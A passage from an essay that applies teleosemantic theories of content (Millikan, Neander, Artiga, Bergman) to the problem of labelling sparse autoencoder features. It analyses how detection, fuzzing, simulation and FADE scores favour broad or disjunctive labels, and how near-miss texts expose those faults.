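Biologists can't rerun evolution, so the test for an organism compares possible histories. If the black dots in the frog's habitat had been pellets, the frog's mechanism would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a mechanism that responded to red triangles. According to this argument, the mechanism tracks flies, and black dots are just how it finds them. Artiga reports that most teleosemantic theorists have relied on some form of this reasoning.

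The argument resembles Fodor's asymmetric dependence, and it has a similar weakness. The answer depends on what one holds fixed and which outcome one considers. Here are two possible outcomes for the frog:

| What the frog meets | Does state X occur? | If the frog snaps at it anyway, does it get food? |
|---|---|---|
| A small, dark, moving insect | Yes | Yes |
| A small, dark, moving pellet | Yes | No |
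| An insect lying still | No | Yes |

Neander takes the visible features as the content because whether X occurs depends on them. Millikan takes "food" as the content because whether the frog gets food depends on whether the thing is edible. Artiga notes in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that on an approach like Millikan's, we hold the state fixed and ask what else the consumer needed to succeed.

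Sober's distinction doesn't help us choose between these outcomes, because both properties helped to cause the selection. Detecting small dark things got frogs fed, and the food helped them reproduce. Neander illustrates this with a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The change increases the antelope's oxygen uptake, which lets it move to higher ground. The better grass there makes it healthier, so it has more offspring. Selection favoured the gene for all these effects, so they all seem to be part of its function.

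The distinction can therefore exclude a side effect, such as a heart's thumping, but it can't separate a cause from that cause's own effects. In the case of the girl's horse state, it excludes cows from a disjunctive content because they are a side effect. She would have kept the state even if she had never seen a cow at night, because it helped her find horses, but she wouldn't have kept it if it had never occurred for horses. If the state had also kept her from walking into large animals in the dark, its occurrences for cows would have helped to preserve it too, and a content that included cows would be justified.

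### Comparing two candidates

The contrastive test compares two properties that both caused the selection, to determine why one rather than the other should be the content. Neander uses such a comparison to explain why a state in the frog's visual system represents an object and not the light the object reflects. Selection favoured the visual system for responding to both, but it responded to the object by responding to the light, not the other way round, so the object is the content. Under Shea's rule about intermediaries, the content is likewise the fly rather than the pattern on the retina.

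The result depends on which candidates one compares. The counterfactual argument about possible histories favors "fly" over "black dot". But if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved a mechanism for catching something else that was, which favors "food" over "fly". In 1995 Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths extended the argument. If food had not improved the frogs' fitness, they would have evolved to catch whatever did. The frog must therefore represent "fitness-enhancing thing". By the same argument, every evolved representation in every animal has that content, so it is as uninformative about any particular state as the label "text".

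Goode and Griffiths took this absurd result as a refutation of the argument, and blamed a misuse of Sober's distinction. Artiga thinks Goode and Griffiths misused the distinction too. Another response is to limit the candidates before comparing them. Neander allows only properties that the producing system can respond to, and no visual system responds to fitness as such. Shea points out that frogs have other mechanisms for other prey. If the states of all these mechanisms represented "object worth eating", the description would leave out the differences between the mechanisms, which help explain how the frog performs its various tasks. He therefore expects states with different effects on later processing to have different contents, other things being equal.

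These limits rule out "fitness-enhancing thing", but they yield different contents. Neander's gives "small, dark, moving thing", and Shea's gives something like "fly". Both the counterfactual and the contrastive test require first deciding what the content should explain, such as the frog's perception or its success in catching food.

### Properties that no history separates

Fodor later argued that some properties are too closely connected for any selection history to separate them. For example, every triangle has both three sides and three angles, and Fodor assumed it to be a law of nature that every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply that depends on whether the two properties have the same causal powers. Hearts and kidneys do different things, so having one can affect selection in ways that having the other doesn't.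 If having three sides and having three angles have exactly the same causal powers, they are arguably one property, and someone who thinks of it in two ways has two vehicles with the same content.

This reply concerns what makes a content correct, but a researcher may still not be able to tell which content is correct. If every ball ever put into Sober's toy was either small and red or large and yellow, records of where they landed would fit both "small balls fall" and "red balls fall". Only one of these properties determined which balls fell, but to find out which, the researcher would need to examine the holes or try a ball with a different combination of size and color, such as a small yellow one.

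Invented disjunctions cause a different problem. Every fly in the frog's history was also a "fly or flying pig", so a state that helped frogs by indicating flies also helped them by indicating flies or flying pigs. The counterfactual test excluded cows at night, but it can't exclude flying pigs, because no pig ever caused the state. Artiga agrees with the philosopher Kim Sterelny that excluding such artificial properties is a general problem in philosophy, and that it's unfair to expect a theory of content to solve it. Bergman discusses the disjunction "an insect before some future date or a pellet after it", which also fits everything that has happened so far. He thinks teleosemantic theorists can reasonably assume a distinction between natural and artificial resemblances, as philosophers do elsewhere.

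Shea prefers natural properties to disjunctions of specific cases because such disjunctions rarely work well in causal explanations. Suppose that frogs evolved by catching only three species of fly. "Species 1, 2 or 3" covers every catch, but it leaves out the shared reason that all three are good to catch, which "fly" captures. "Fly" is therefore a better candidate for the content, even though it includes species that the frogs never met.

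So there are two ways to remove a disjunct. One is to show that the cases it covers occurred but did nothing to preserve the state, as with the cows. The other is to show that it makes the explanation worse, as with the list of species. The second would not be enough for a purely correlational theory, because cows at night do cause the horse state, and any account of its causes has to include them.

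### Swampman

Historical theories also face the Swampman objection. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a being, physically identical to him, that forms when particles collide by accident. Swampman would talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on a historical theory his parts have no functions and his brain states represent nothing. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, considers this the most serious threat to historical theories.

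Some defenders of teleosemantics question the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that accidentally assembles a copy of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of petrol. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it hasn't failed at anything, even though we might want to call it broken. Dretske thought that our intuitions about Swampman's thoughts might be equally misleading.

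Millikan and Neander argue that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is irrelevant, and compare content to water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical structure would not be water, even if everyone took it for water. Similarly, if having content depends on history, Swampman's states might look like thoughts without being thoughts. Consciousness makes this harder to accept. If Swampman's physical structure is enough to give him a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he sees something red, and that looks like a state with content.

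Other philosophers also explain content in terms of functions, but define functions without appealing to history. Timothy Schroeder bases functions on regulation, in which a system uses feedback to correct departures from a goal state. Bence Nanay bases them on what would increase an organism's fitness. On his view, a failing heart has the function of pumping because pumping would increase the organism's fitness, regardless of what happened to the organism's ancestors.

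Hundertmark objects that both theories depend on what a system would do, which in turn depends on the conditions it is in. Schroeder's theory, for example, requires that the visual system would correct a representation that didn't match the world. If the conditions are the actual ones, a blindfold or a dark room prevents the correction, and the person's visual states lose their content. If they are the standard conditions for such a system, something has to make them standard, most plausibly past design or selection, and the theory would then depend on history after all.

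Swampman shows that a historical theory has an implausible consequence in an imaginary case. A critic might also point out that scientists often don't know the relevant history of a real state, so even a correct historical theory may not tell them what that state represents.

### Artiga's proposed solution

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy. Horizontal indeterminacy concerns different points along the causal chain, such as a mosquito and the pattern of light it produces on a dragonfly's eye. Vertical indeterminacy concerns different properties of the same thing. The mosquito is small, nutritious and not poisonous, and all these properties helped make catching it worthwhile.

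Artiga thinks that Millikan's theory solves the horizontal problem, because the system that steers the dragonfly towards its prey needs a mosquito, not a pattern of light. But the theory leaves the vertical problem open. Manolo Martínez proposed that the content is a natural cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Artiga objects that this doesn't exclude the light pattern, and that an animal may represent a single property, such as redness, which is not a cluster.

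Artiga's own method starts with Millikan's and then adds a step. Let $P$ be the set of properties that explain the consumer's past success. The content is the property in $P$ that best explains why the others occur together. Artiga measures this partly by scope, meaning how many of the other properties it explains. For the dragonfly, if we assume that it eats only mosquitoes,

$$P = \{\text{mosquito},\ \text{small},\ \text{nutritious},\ \text{flying},\ \dots\}$$

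Being a mosquito explains why the dragonfly's prey is small, nutritious and able to fly. Being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious, and being nutritious doesn't explain why it flies. The dragonfly's state therefore represents a mosquito. By the same reasoning, honeybees that collect water to cool their nests represent H₂O, since being H₂O explains why the substance is liquid, evaporates and has a cooling effect. This reasoning also seems to exclude "fitness-enhancing thing" as the content, because being good for dragonflies doesn't explain why mosquitoes have wings.

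Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. None of these categories explains the others, so Artiga's method gives a content like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper". He accepts this, and adds that "bug" would be a roughly accurate translation if the list is long enough. Shea's reasoning about the three species of fly would instead favour the general category from the start, because he looks for a category that explains the success better than the list does.

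Artiga also has to explain why content should depend on what holds a group of properties together. One of his arguments is that this dependence helps to explain behaviour. On his view, a toad snaps at small pieces of cardboard because it falsely represents a fly. But on a theory like Neander's, the toad correctly represents a small moving thing, which explains the snap just as well. So the argument is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't already think the toad has made a mistake.

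### Whether some indeterminacy is real

Bergman doubts that the frog's state, X, must have a single content. Theorists have disagreed for decades about whether X means "speck" or "insect", and he suggests that they may be describing different aspects of the same state. He calls the set of contents that a theory assigns to a state the state's "indeterminacy profile". An indeterminate state can still exclude some contents. X's profile contains both "there is a speck flitting by" and "there is an insect flitting by", but nothing about the moon landing.

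A profile differs from a disjunctive content. If X meant "speck or insect", it would be true of a passing pellet, since the pellet is a speck. On Bergman's view, each content in the profile sets its own standard, so X is correct about the pellet in one respect and incorrect in another. Error is still possible, but it comes in degrees and depends on the respect considered. One objection is that a representation should simply be true or false. Bergman replies that correctness may not be the same as truth, particularly for states unlike sentences, although he admits that this leaves some questions about truth unanswered.

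The contents in a profile are also informative in different ways. X is a better sign of specks than of insects, but the frog's snapping makes more sense if an insect is there than if there is only a speck. Giving both contents is therefore more informative than giving either alone. Bergman's basic version of teleosemantics also allows the content "there is an image on the retina", which almost nobody accepts as what the frog represents. He leaves open whether to accept that content too or to narrow the theory.

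Bergman limits this view to simple states like the frog's, and expects most beliefs and sentences to have determinate contents. He had earlier used vague words such as "tall" as evidence that indeterminacy is real, but he now thinks vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. X clearly meets the conditions for meaning both "speck" and "insect", whereas it is unclear whether "tall" meets the condition for meaning any exact height.

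Scientists nevertheless usually assign a single content to each state. To explain this, Bergman borrows Frances Egan's idea that researchers choose whichever content is useful for explaining the capacity they are studying. Someone studying how frogs find enough to eat may say that X represents an insect, while someone studying how the frog's brain processes images may say that it represents a speck. Unlike Egan, Bergman thinks that such descriptions capture an objective fact about content, and that the profile limits which ones researchers can correctly use.

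## Evidence from activation scores, and why they favour broad labels

Tests based on teleosemantic theories require information about what a state does or how it came to exist. Researchers with thousands of features to label mostly use a test that is easier to run. They give a language model only the label, ask it to predict when the feature fires, and score the label by the accuracy of the predictions.

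Such a score measures correlation, so it favours labels that include a feature's errors. The usual scores also hardly penalise a label for being too broad, because evaluators mostly test labels on texts that even a broad label gets right.

### How a scorer tests a label

The first widely used test was simulation, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. As Paulo and colleagues describe it, the scorer reads the label and a text, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The evaluators then compute the correlation between the predicted activity $\hat{a}$ and the real activity $a$:

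$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, \hat{a})}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_{\hat{a}}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activity, and 0 means they are no better than chance. The texts are usually a mixture of those that activate the feature most strongly and random ones.

Paulo and colleagues objected that simulation concentrates on activating texts, although these make up less than 0.01% of the relevant texts for an SAE feature. They thought it more important for a label to help someone tell activating texts from non-activating ones. Simulation is also expensive. They estimated that even the cheaper of two versions would cost $3,600 per 100,000 features with Llama 70b as the scorer.

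They therefore proposed two tests that treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the scorer reads the label and five texts, and predicts whether the feature fires on each text, answering 1 or 0. In fuzzing, the evaluators mark some tokens in each text, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. For example, if the label describes positions in American football, "tight end" fits the label, while "about" and "men", marked in a text about coaches, do not. Detection costs about $590 per 100,000 features and fuzzing about $680.

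The two tests can give the same label different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires mostly on the word "is" in certain sentences. Its label mentioned verbs that link a subject to additional information, and it scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The label described the right kind of word but not the context in which the feature fires on it. The scorer could therefore match a marked "is" to the label, but when given whole texts without marks, it predicted activation in sentences where the feature did not fire, since nearly any sentence could contain such a verb.

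All three tests are still in use. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), most evaluations of SAE features depend on one language model writing labels and another scoring them. Kim and colleagues combine three explainers with three scores and treat agreement among them as a sign that a label is reliable, although they acknowledge that explainers may agree because they share biases.

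### A worked example with a broad label

Suppose a feature fires on 1 text in 10,000, all of them about the Dart programming language, and 1 text in 100 is about programming of some kind. An evaluator tests the label "programming" on 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random texts that don't, using a scorer that always recognises a text about programming.

A common way to sum up the result is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating texts and the accuracy on silent texts. If $R$ is the label's recall and $C$ is the share of silent texts that the label covers, then

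$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{R + (1 - C)}{2}$$

Every Dart text is about programming, so $R = 1$. Only about 1% of the silent texts are about programming, so $C \approx 0.01$ and the expected score is about 0.995. However, if someone used the label to search the whole corpus for texts that activate the feature, 99 out of 100 results would be wrong.

| Label | Share of all texts it covers | Expected balanced accuracy | Precision over the corpus |
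|---|---|---|---|
| "Dart" | 0.01% | 1.000 | 100% |
| "programming" | 1% | 0.995 | 1% |
| "technology" | 10% | 0.950 | 0.1% |
| "text" | 100% | 0.500 | 0.01% |

The score looks good because half of the test texts activate the feature, compared with only 1 in 10,000 texts in the corpus. In the test, nearly every text about programming is a Dart text.

A broad label can even score higher than the correct one. The scorer reads short snippets, and some snippets of Dart code may look like another language. If the scorer recognises only 45 of the 50 as Dart, the label "Dart" has a recall of 0.9 and scores 0.95. If it still recognises all 50 as programming, the label "programming" still scores 0.995. Missing a tenth of the activating texts lowers the score as much as wrongly covering a tenth of the non-activating ones.

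An evaluator might try to correct for this by calculating the precision from the feature's real frequency $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi)\,C}$$

But 50 random texts are too few to estimate $C$. There is a 61% chance that none of them is about programming, in which case the estimated precision is 100%. If exactly one is about programming, the estimate falls to 0.5%. The evaluator would need about a thousand random silent texts to expect ten about programming.

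Choosing better silent texts solves the problem with less work. If all 50 silent texts are about programming in other languages, the label "programming" fits all of them and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Changing the silent texts has lowered the score by nearly half, even though the label and the feature are the same.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Most features in their data are active on fewer than 0.1% of the texts, so randomly chosen texts on which a feature is inactive seldom contain the word that activates it. Detection scores therefore can't show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in a particular context. They expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific, and suggest choosing inactive texts from those that activate similar features.

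Labels that cover almost everything do score poorly. One feature in their study fires on text about food, often leftovers. An explainer given examples from the whole range of activity produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection. A label written from the strongest activations mentioned food and scored 0.89. This fits the table above, in which "text" scores poorly and "programming" does not. However, detection scores barely differ between a label at the right level and one that is a hundred times too broad.

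This affects the advice researchers draw from the scores. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, labels written from the whole range of activity scored higher on average than labels written from the strongest activations. The narrower labels were better at excluding texts that don't activate the feature, but any non-empty label excludes nearly all such texts when they are chosen at random, so this advantage could do little to raise their scores.

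### Why a perfect score can include an error

A label can also score too well by including too much detail. If 45 of the 50 texts that activate the French feature are in French and 5 are short pieces of Catalan, the label "French" scores 0.95 and "French, or a few words of Catalan" scores 1.0.

Adding harder texts on which the feature is silent doesn't help. The evaluator could add Spanish, Italian and long passages of Catalan, and the disjunctive label would correctly exclude them all. A label loses points on these texts only if it covers them, and a complete list of the activating conditions covers none of them. For the feature that fires on tide tables and wedding vows, the label "tide tables or wedding vows" also scores 1.0, and it is correct. So a label can score perfectly whether its second condition is part of the feature's content or a case in which the feature fires by mistake.

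An example from Paulo and colleagues shows how hard this is to judge in practice. Given only the strongest activations of a certain feature, the explainer produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Given the whole range, it produced a label about buffers, zones or cushions, or else "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the heroine of a television show. The disjunctive label scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74.

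There are at least three explanations for the higher score. The feature might respond to the letters "buff", which would be a simpler description than the list. It might be polysemantic and represent both buffers and Buffy. Or it might have formed to detect buffers and fire on "Buffy" by mistake because the words look alike. The disjunctive label predicts the activations better in all three cases, so its score doesn't favour any of them. To choose between them, a researcher could check whether other words containing "buff" activate the feature, and whether the model treats Buffy as a kind of buffer.

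### Separate measures for different faults

A single score combines several faults that a label can have. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, replace it with four measures. Three concern the feature's activity:

- **Clarity.** A language model writes texts that fit the label, and the evaluators compare the feature's activity on them with its activity on random natural texts.
- **Responsiveness.** A language model rates natural texts by how clearly they express the label. The evaluators check whether the texts that clearly express it activate the feature more than those that don't.
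- **Purity.** Using the same ratings, the evaluators check whether the feature's strong activations occur only on texts that express the label.

The fourth measure, faithfulness, concerns the effect of changing the feature's activity on what the model writes.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. The evaluators pair each text that fits the label with each text that doesn't, and calculate the share of pairs $p$ in which the fitting text activates the feature more strongly. The score is $|2p - 1|$, so it is 0 when neither group tends to activate the feature more strongly and 1 when every text in one group activates it more strongly than every text in the other.

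Purity is a form of average precision, but Puri and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of the label, whereas recall and precision here describe the label as a predictor of the feature. Their precision is the share of strongly activating texts that fit the label, which is close to the label's recall. Clarity best shows whether a label is precise. A language model asked for texts about programming will probably write about Python or Java, and a Dart feature will not activate on most of them.

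This measure caught several over-broad labels. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt". Texts that a language model wrote about belts didn't activate it, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high, probably for the same reason as in the Dart example. The evaluators rated 500 natural texts for each feature, 50 with the strongest activations and 450 from the lower ranges, and few of those 450 would mention a belt.

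Another label described the frequent presence of the word "self" in object-oriented programming. The feature fires on only some instances of the word, but its responsiveness was 0.93 and its purity 0.81. A third label described the word "make" in all its forms, and a fourth described expressions that introduce lists or explanations. Both features respond to a particular word in a specific context, so texts written from the labels failed to activate them reliably. If a label is broad enough, natural texts can also show that it is too broad. Puri and colleagues give one example in which responsiveness and purity were both low because the label covered too much.

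The comparison between small and large SAEs supports this explanation of why natural texts don't reveal the fault. Puri and colleagues evaluated a thousand random features at a time. They used two SAEs on the same layer of a small Gemma model and two sets of labels, their own and those on Neuronpedia.

| Labels | Features in the SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
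| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Clarity fell the most in both cases. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, so texts written from a slightly inaccurate label would activate a feature in a small SAE but not the corresponding feature in a large one. Paulo and colleagues, who tested labels against random silent texts, found instead that SAEs with more features scored higher. The studies used different models, but the results are consistent with the worked example. A narrower feature is easy to separate from random text even if its label is too broad, but it is harder to activate with texts written from that label.

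Puri and colleagues also compared their measures with simulation, which they say tends to favour broad explanations. They examined labels that an explainer had written for neurons in a Llama model. Earlier researchers had trained this explainer on labels with high simulation scores. One label, for names such as "Bryson" and "Bryony", had a simulation score of 0.77 but a purity near zero, because the neuron also fires on certain uses of "is" and on patterns in code. This label was too narrow because it described only one of several things that activate a polysemantic neuron. The tenth of the neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than average, and lower purity.

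### Writing texts to fit a label

*SAEExplainer* uses a feature's activations on generated texts to train an explainer as well as to check its labels. The explainer is a language model that receives the feature's direction inside its own activations, without any example texts. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, then writes six candidate labels for each new feature. Another model writes four texts for each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's strongest activation on any of the four texts. Further training makes the explainer prefer labels like the high-scoring candidates.

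Neuronpedia had labelled the real Dart feature as web development. A text written from that label described buttons in an HTML template and produced an activation of 0. A text written from the new label, which named Dart and several parts of its libraries, produced 135.54. The feature's highest recorded activation was about 81, but that came from natural text, whereas the generated sentence packed Dart terms into a single line. The higher value therefore doesn't mean that the new label describes ordinary activations better. The zero is more informative, although it comes from a single text, because a label is too broad if most texts that fit it don't activate the feature.

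A larger test measured how often this happens. For each of 300 features per layer that the explainer had not seen in training, a language model wrote ten texts from the label. A text passed if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's recorded maximum. Across six layers in three models, texts from Neuronpedia's default labels passed 16% to 38% of the time. The pass rate was 19% to 56% with labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 27% to 58% with the trained explainer's labels, so some of the imprecision comes from weaker explainers, not from the features.

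A failure in this test doesn't always mean that the label is too broad, since a text that activates the feature weakly also fails. *SAEExplainer* includes a looser test, in which a language model writes five texts that fit the label and five unrelated texts. The label passes if the first group has the higher average activation. On one layer, Neuronpedia's labels passed this test for 63% of features, although only 21% of their texts had passed the stricter one. A broad label can pass the looser test if just one of its five texts is about the right topic, because the unrelated texts will almost never activate the feature.

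Unrelated features sometimes get similar labels, which is another sign that the labels are too broad. *SAEExplainer* took 2,000 features from a Llama model and selected the 10% of pairs whose directions were least alike. Of these pairs, 15.9% had Neuronpedia labels whose similarity was in the top 10% for all pairs, compared with the 10% expected if labels had nothing to do with directions. In one such pair, Neuronpedia described both features as technical terms, one related to web development and the other to databases. With the trained explainer's labels, the share fell to 3.7%.

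Unlike detection, a test on generated texts favours narrow labels. If the label of the Dart feature were "Dart code that schedules an asynchronous task", every text written from it might activate the feature, even if the label missed most of the activating texts in the corpus. *SAEExplainer* found signs of this bias. When the explainer chose from ten candidates per feature instead of two, more of the generated texts activated the features, but the labels described the features' effects on the model's output less accurately. The paper attributes this to the labels becoming narrower in meaning.

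The same training may keep an error disjunct from appearing, though it can't remove one. A label gets a high score if it leads to one strongly activating text, so training doesn't reward the explainer for mentioning a weaker second cause. For the French feature, the explainer would probably write "French". For the feature that responds to tide tables and wedding vows, it might name only the topic that activates the feature more strongly. The same incentive would then produce a correct label for the French feature and a wrong one for the other.

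### How much the score depends on the procedure

Comparing labels by their scores also requires that the scores be repeatable. van der Ben and colleagues tested this with about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the corpus, the random draw of activating texts, the explainer, or the wording of the label. They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

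$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score across conditions. A value near 1 means each feature keeps roughly the same score across conditions, and a value below 0.5 counts as poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

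| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of activating texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Changes of wording mostly have little effect on the scores, except for fuzzing, but a new draw of texts from the same corpus can change which features score highest. With simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. This instability doesn't show in the averages. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora. The choice of procedure also accounted for more of the variation in scores than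 the type of SAE did, so a difference between two papers' scores may reflect their procedures rather than their SAEs.

A low ICC can mean that the scores are noisy, but it can also mean that the features all have similar scores, so that even a little noise changes their order. A low value across corpora may reflect a feature that really behaves differently on encyclopedia articles and on code. Van der Ben and colleagues tested one scorer and one layer per model, and don't claim that their result holds for others. Their conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable also seems to conflict with an earlier study by Paulo and colleagues, who had people rate how well labels fitted texts and found that fuzzing agreed with the ratings better than simulation or detection did. But a score can match human opinion on average and still change from one run to the next. The ratings also don't measure how many other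 texts a label would fit.

The choice of texts matters even more for a disjunctive label. Suppose 1 in 50 texts that activate the French feature is in Catalan. A random draw of 50 activating texts has a 36% chance of containing no Catalan, in which case "French" and "French, or a few words of Catalan" get the same score. In other draws, the disjunction scores slightly higher. Averaging over many draws could remove the noise, but the average would favour the disjunction. Van der Ben and colleagues make a similar distinction, explaining that they tested whether scores are reliable, not whether they are valid.

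### Scores for random features

Paulo and colleagues tested the detection score on two baselines where there should be little to find. Random labels had a median score of 0.51, about what guessing would produce. Labels for the features of an SAE with random, untrained weights had a median of 0.54, while labels for trained SAEs had a median of about 0.74. By this measure, training an SAE produces features that are easier to describe.

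A harder baseline keeps the SAE's training but randomises the language model underneath it. Puri and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, whose title states its finding. In *Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues ask whether trained SAEs beat random baselines. Van der Ben and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that SAEs can do well on reconstruction and sparsity while detecting only a small subset of the true features.

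The baseline in Paulo and colleagues' study doesn't resolve this challenge, because their untrained SAE was applied to the activations of a trained model. The baseline shows that the SAE's training matters, but not that the scores depend on anything the language model has learned. An untrained network's activations still contain some information about its input words. An SAE trained on those activations could therefore have a unit that fires on French words, and the label "French" could score well.

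This label would be true, since the unit does fire on French, and that is enough if a label only has to state when a unit is active. But an untrained network has not learned to use French words for anything, so on a historical theory of function, the unit has no function and represents nothing. Its activity on a few Catalan words therefore could not be a mistake. A high score would not distinguish this unit from one that a trained model uses to predict French.

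## Evidence from contrasting inputs and contrasting features

A label that is too broad makes wrong predictions about texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature. Random samples rarely include such texts, as the Dart example showed, so an evaluator has to look for them to catch the fault. Evaluators can also contrast features by checking whether a label describes one feature better than it describes others that activate on similar texts.

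### Near-miss texts

In 2024, EleutherAI, an AI research group, illustrated the fault with a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Suppose that 60% of the activations follow "don't" and 40% follow "won't", and that the scorer applies every label perfectly. The balanced accuracy then depends on which texts the evaluator picks from those on which the feature does not fire. Near misses here are other uses of "stop", such as "bus stop".

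| Silent texts in the test | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 50 random and 50 near misses | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 50 near misses | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With random texts, the broad label scores higher than the narrow one, even though the narrow one never predicts an activation that doesn't happen. The narrow label scores higher when near misses are used instead.

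EleutherAI called this a bias towards recall. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) respond in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* by searching for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. They report that these sentences refute labels better than earlier tests and expose biases in existing labelling methods. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) credits Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi with formalising the recall bias of detection scores.

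Ma and colleagues also have the explainer build each label from separate components and refine it over several rounds. This suits polysemantic features, since "tide tables" and "wedding vows" can each have a component. But the explainer could just as easily add a component for the French feature's activity on Catalan.

Random silent texts are still used; Van der Ben and colleagues gave their detection scorer ten random silent sentences per feature. Mixing in harder texts is an improvement, but the scores then depend on the mixture. In the example above, the label "stop" scores 0.75 when half of the silent texts are near misses and would score 0.875 if only a quarter were. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the silent texts were about equally hard.

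### Choosing what to contrast

A near miss has to resemble the activating texts in the right respect. A search for similar sentences might return pleas to end an argument that never use the word "stop". These couldn't show that the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. EleutherAI tried taking non-activating texts from features with similar directions, but noted that its method didn't fully account for similar features activating together. It also considered asking a language model to write near misses, but found that the models of 2024 were not good at writing text that almost contains a concept.

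An easier test is to ask a model for texts that fit the label and check whether they activate the feature. In an example from *SAEExplainer*, Neuronpedia's label for a feature was "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to fit this label failed to activate the feature. Texts written to fit a new label, the word "Hates" in film titles, activated it more strongly than any text on record.

Those texts show that "Hates" in a film title is enough to activate the feature, but not that both parts of the label are necessary. Testing that would require putting "Hates" in an ordinary sentence and another verb, such as "Loves", in a film title. If the feature fired on "She hates mornings", the label would mention film titles only because the examples happened to contain them.

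A contrast between two groups of texts can also mislead if the groups differ in more than one way. Researchers look for "reasoning" features by comparing activity on texts with and without reasoning, but reasoning texts also contain typical phrases, such as "let me check". In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue from a simplified mathematical analysis that the sparsity penalty in SAEs can favour stable, simple correlates of a behaviour over the varied activity that makes up the behaviour itself. A feature chosen by such a comparison may therefore respond to the phrases. They propose inserting individual tokens to test whether these cause the activation, and using a language model to look for counterexamples.

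The way evaluators prepare examples can introduce further differences between them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing tests, in which the scorer judges marked tokens, stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random GPT-2 features. In 91.3% of the activating snippets, the strongest activation was on the central token. Without using the label, a rule that answered "yes" whenever the central token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, and a rule that only counted the marks reached 0.969. The language models that had read the labels scored 0.838.

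The language models did worse than the rules, so they evidently didn't take full advantage of these cues. But nobody can tell from the score how much of the 0.838 came from the label. The paper works out what silent examples would need to look like to remove the cues from the marks, although it doesn't build them.

Contrasts between active and silent texts also leave out how strongly a feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) constructed 80 artificial features whose correct labels were known. For each feature, it added a second label that named the same active and silent scenes but reversed which of the two active scenes made the feature fire more strongly. A scorer that only predicts whether the feature fires cannot distinguish the correct label from the reversed one, and scoring rules that kept the difference in strength did better in the comparison.

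A test of this kind could show that Catalan activates the French feature less strongly than French does. The weaker activations could be mistakes, but they would be correct if the feature represents how much a text resembles French.

### Texts that should activate the feature

Near misses reveal texts that a label covers even though they don't activate the feature. A researcher can also take examples that activate the feature and test whether new texts of the same kind activate it too. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activate it.

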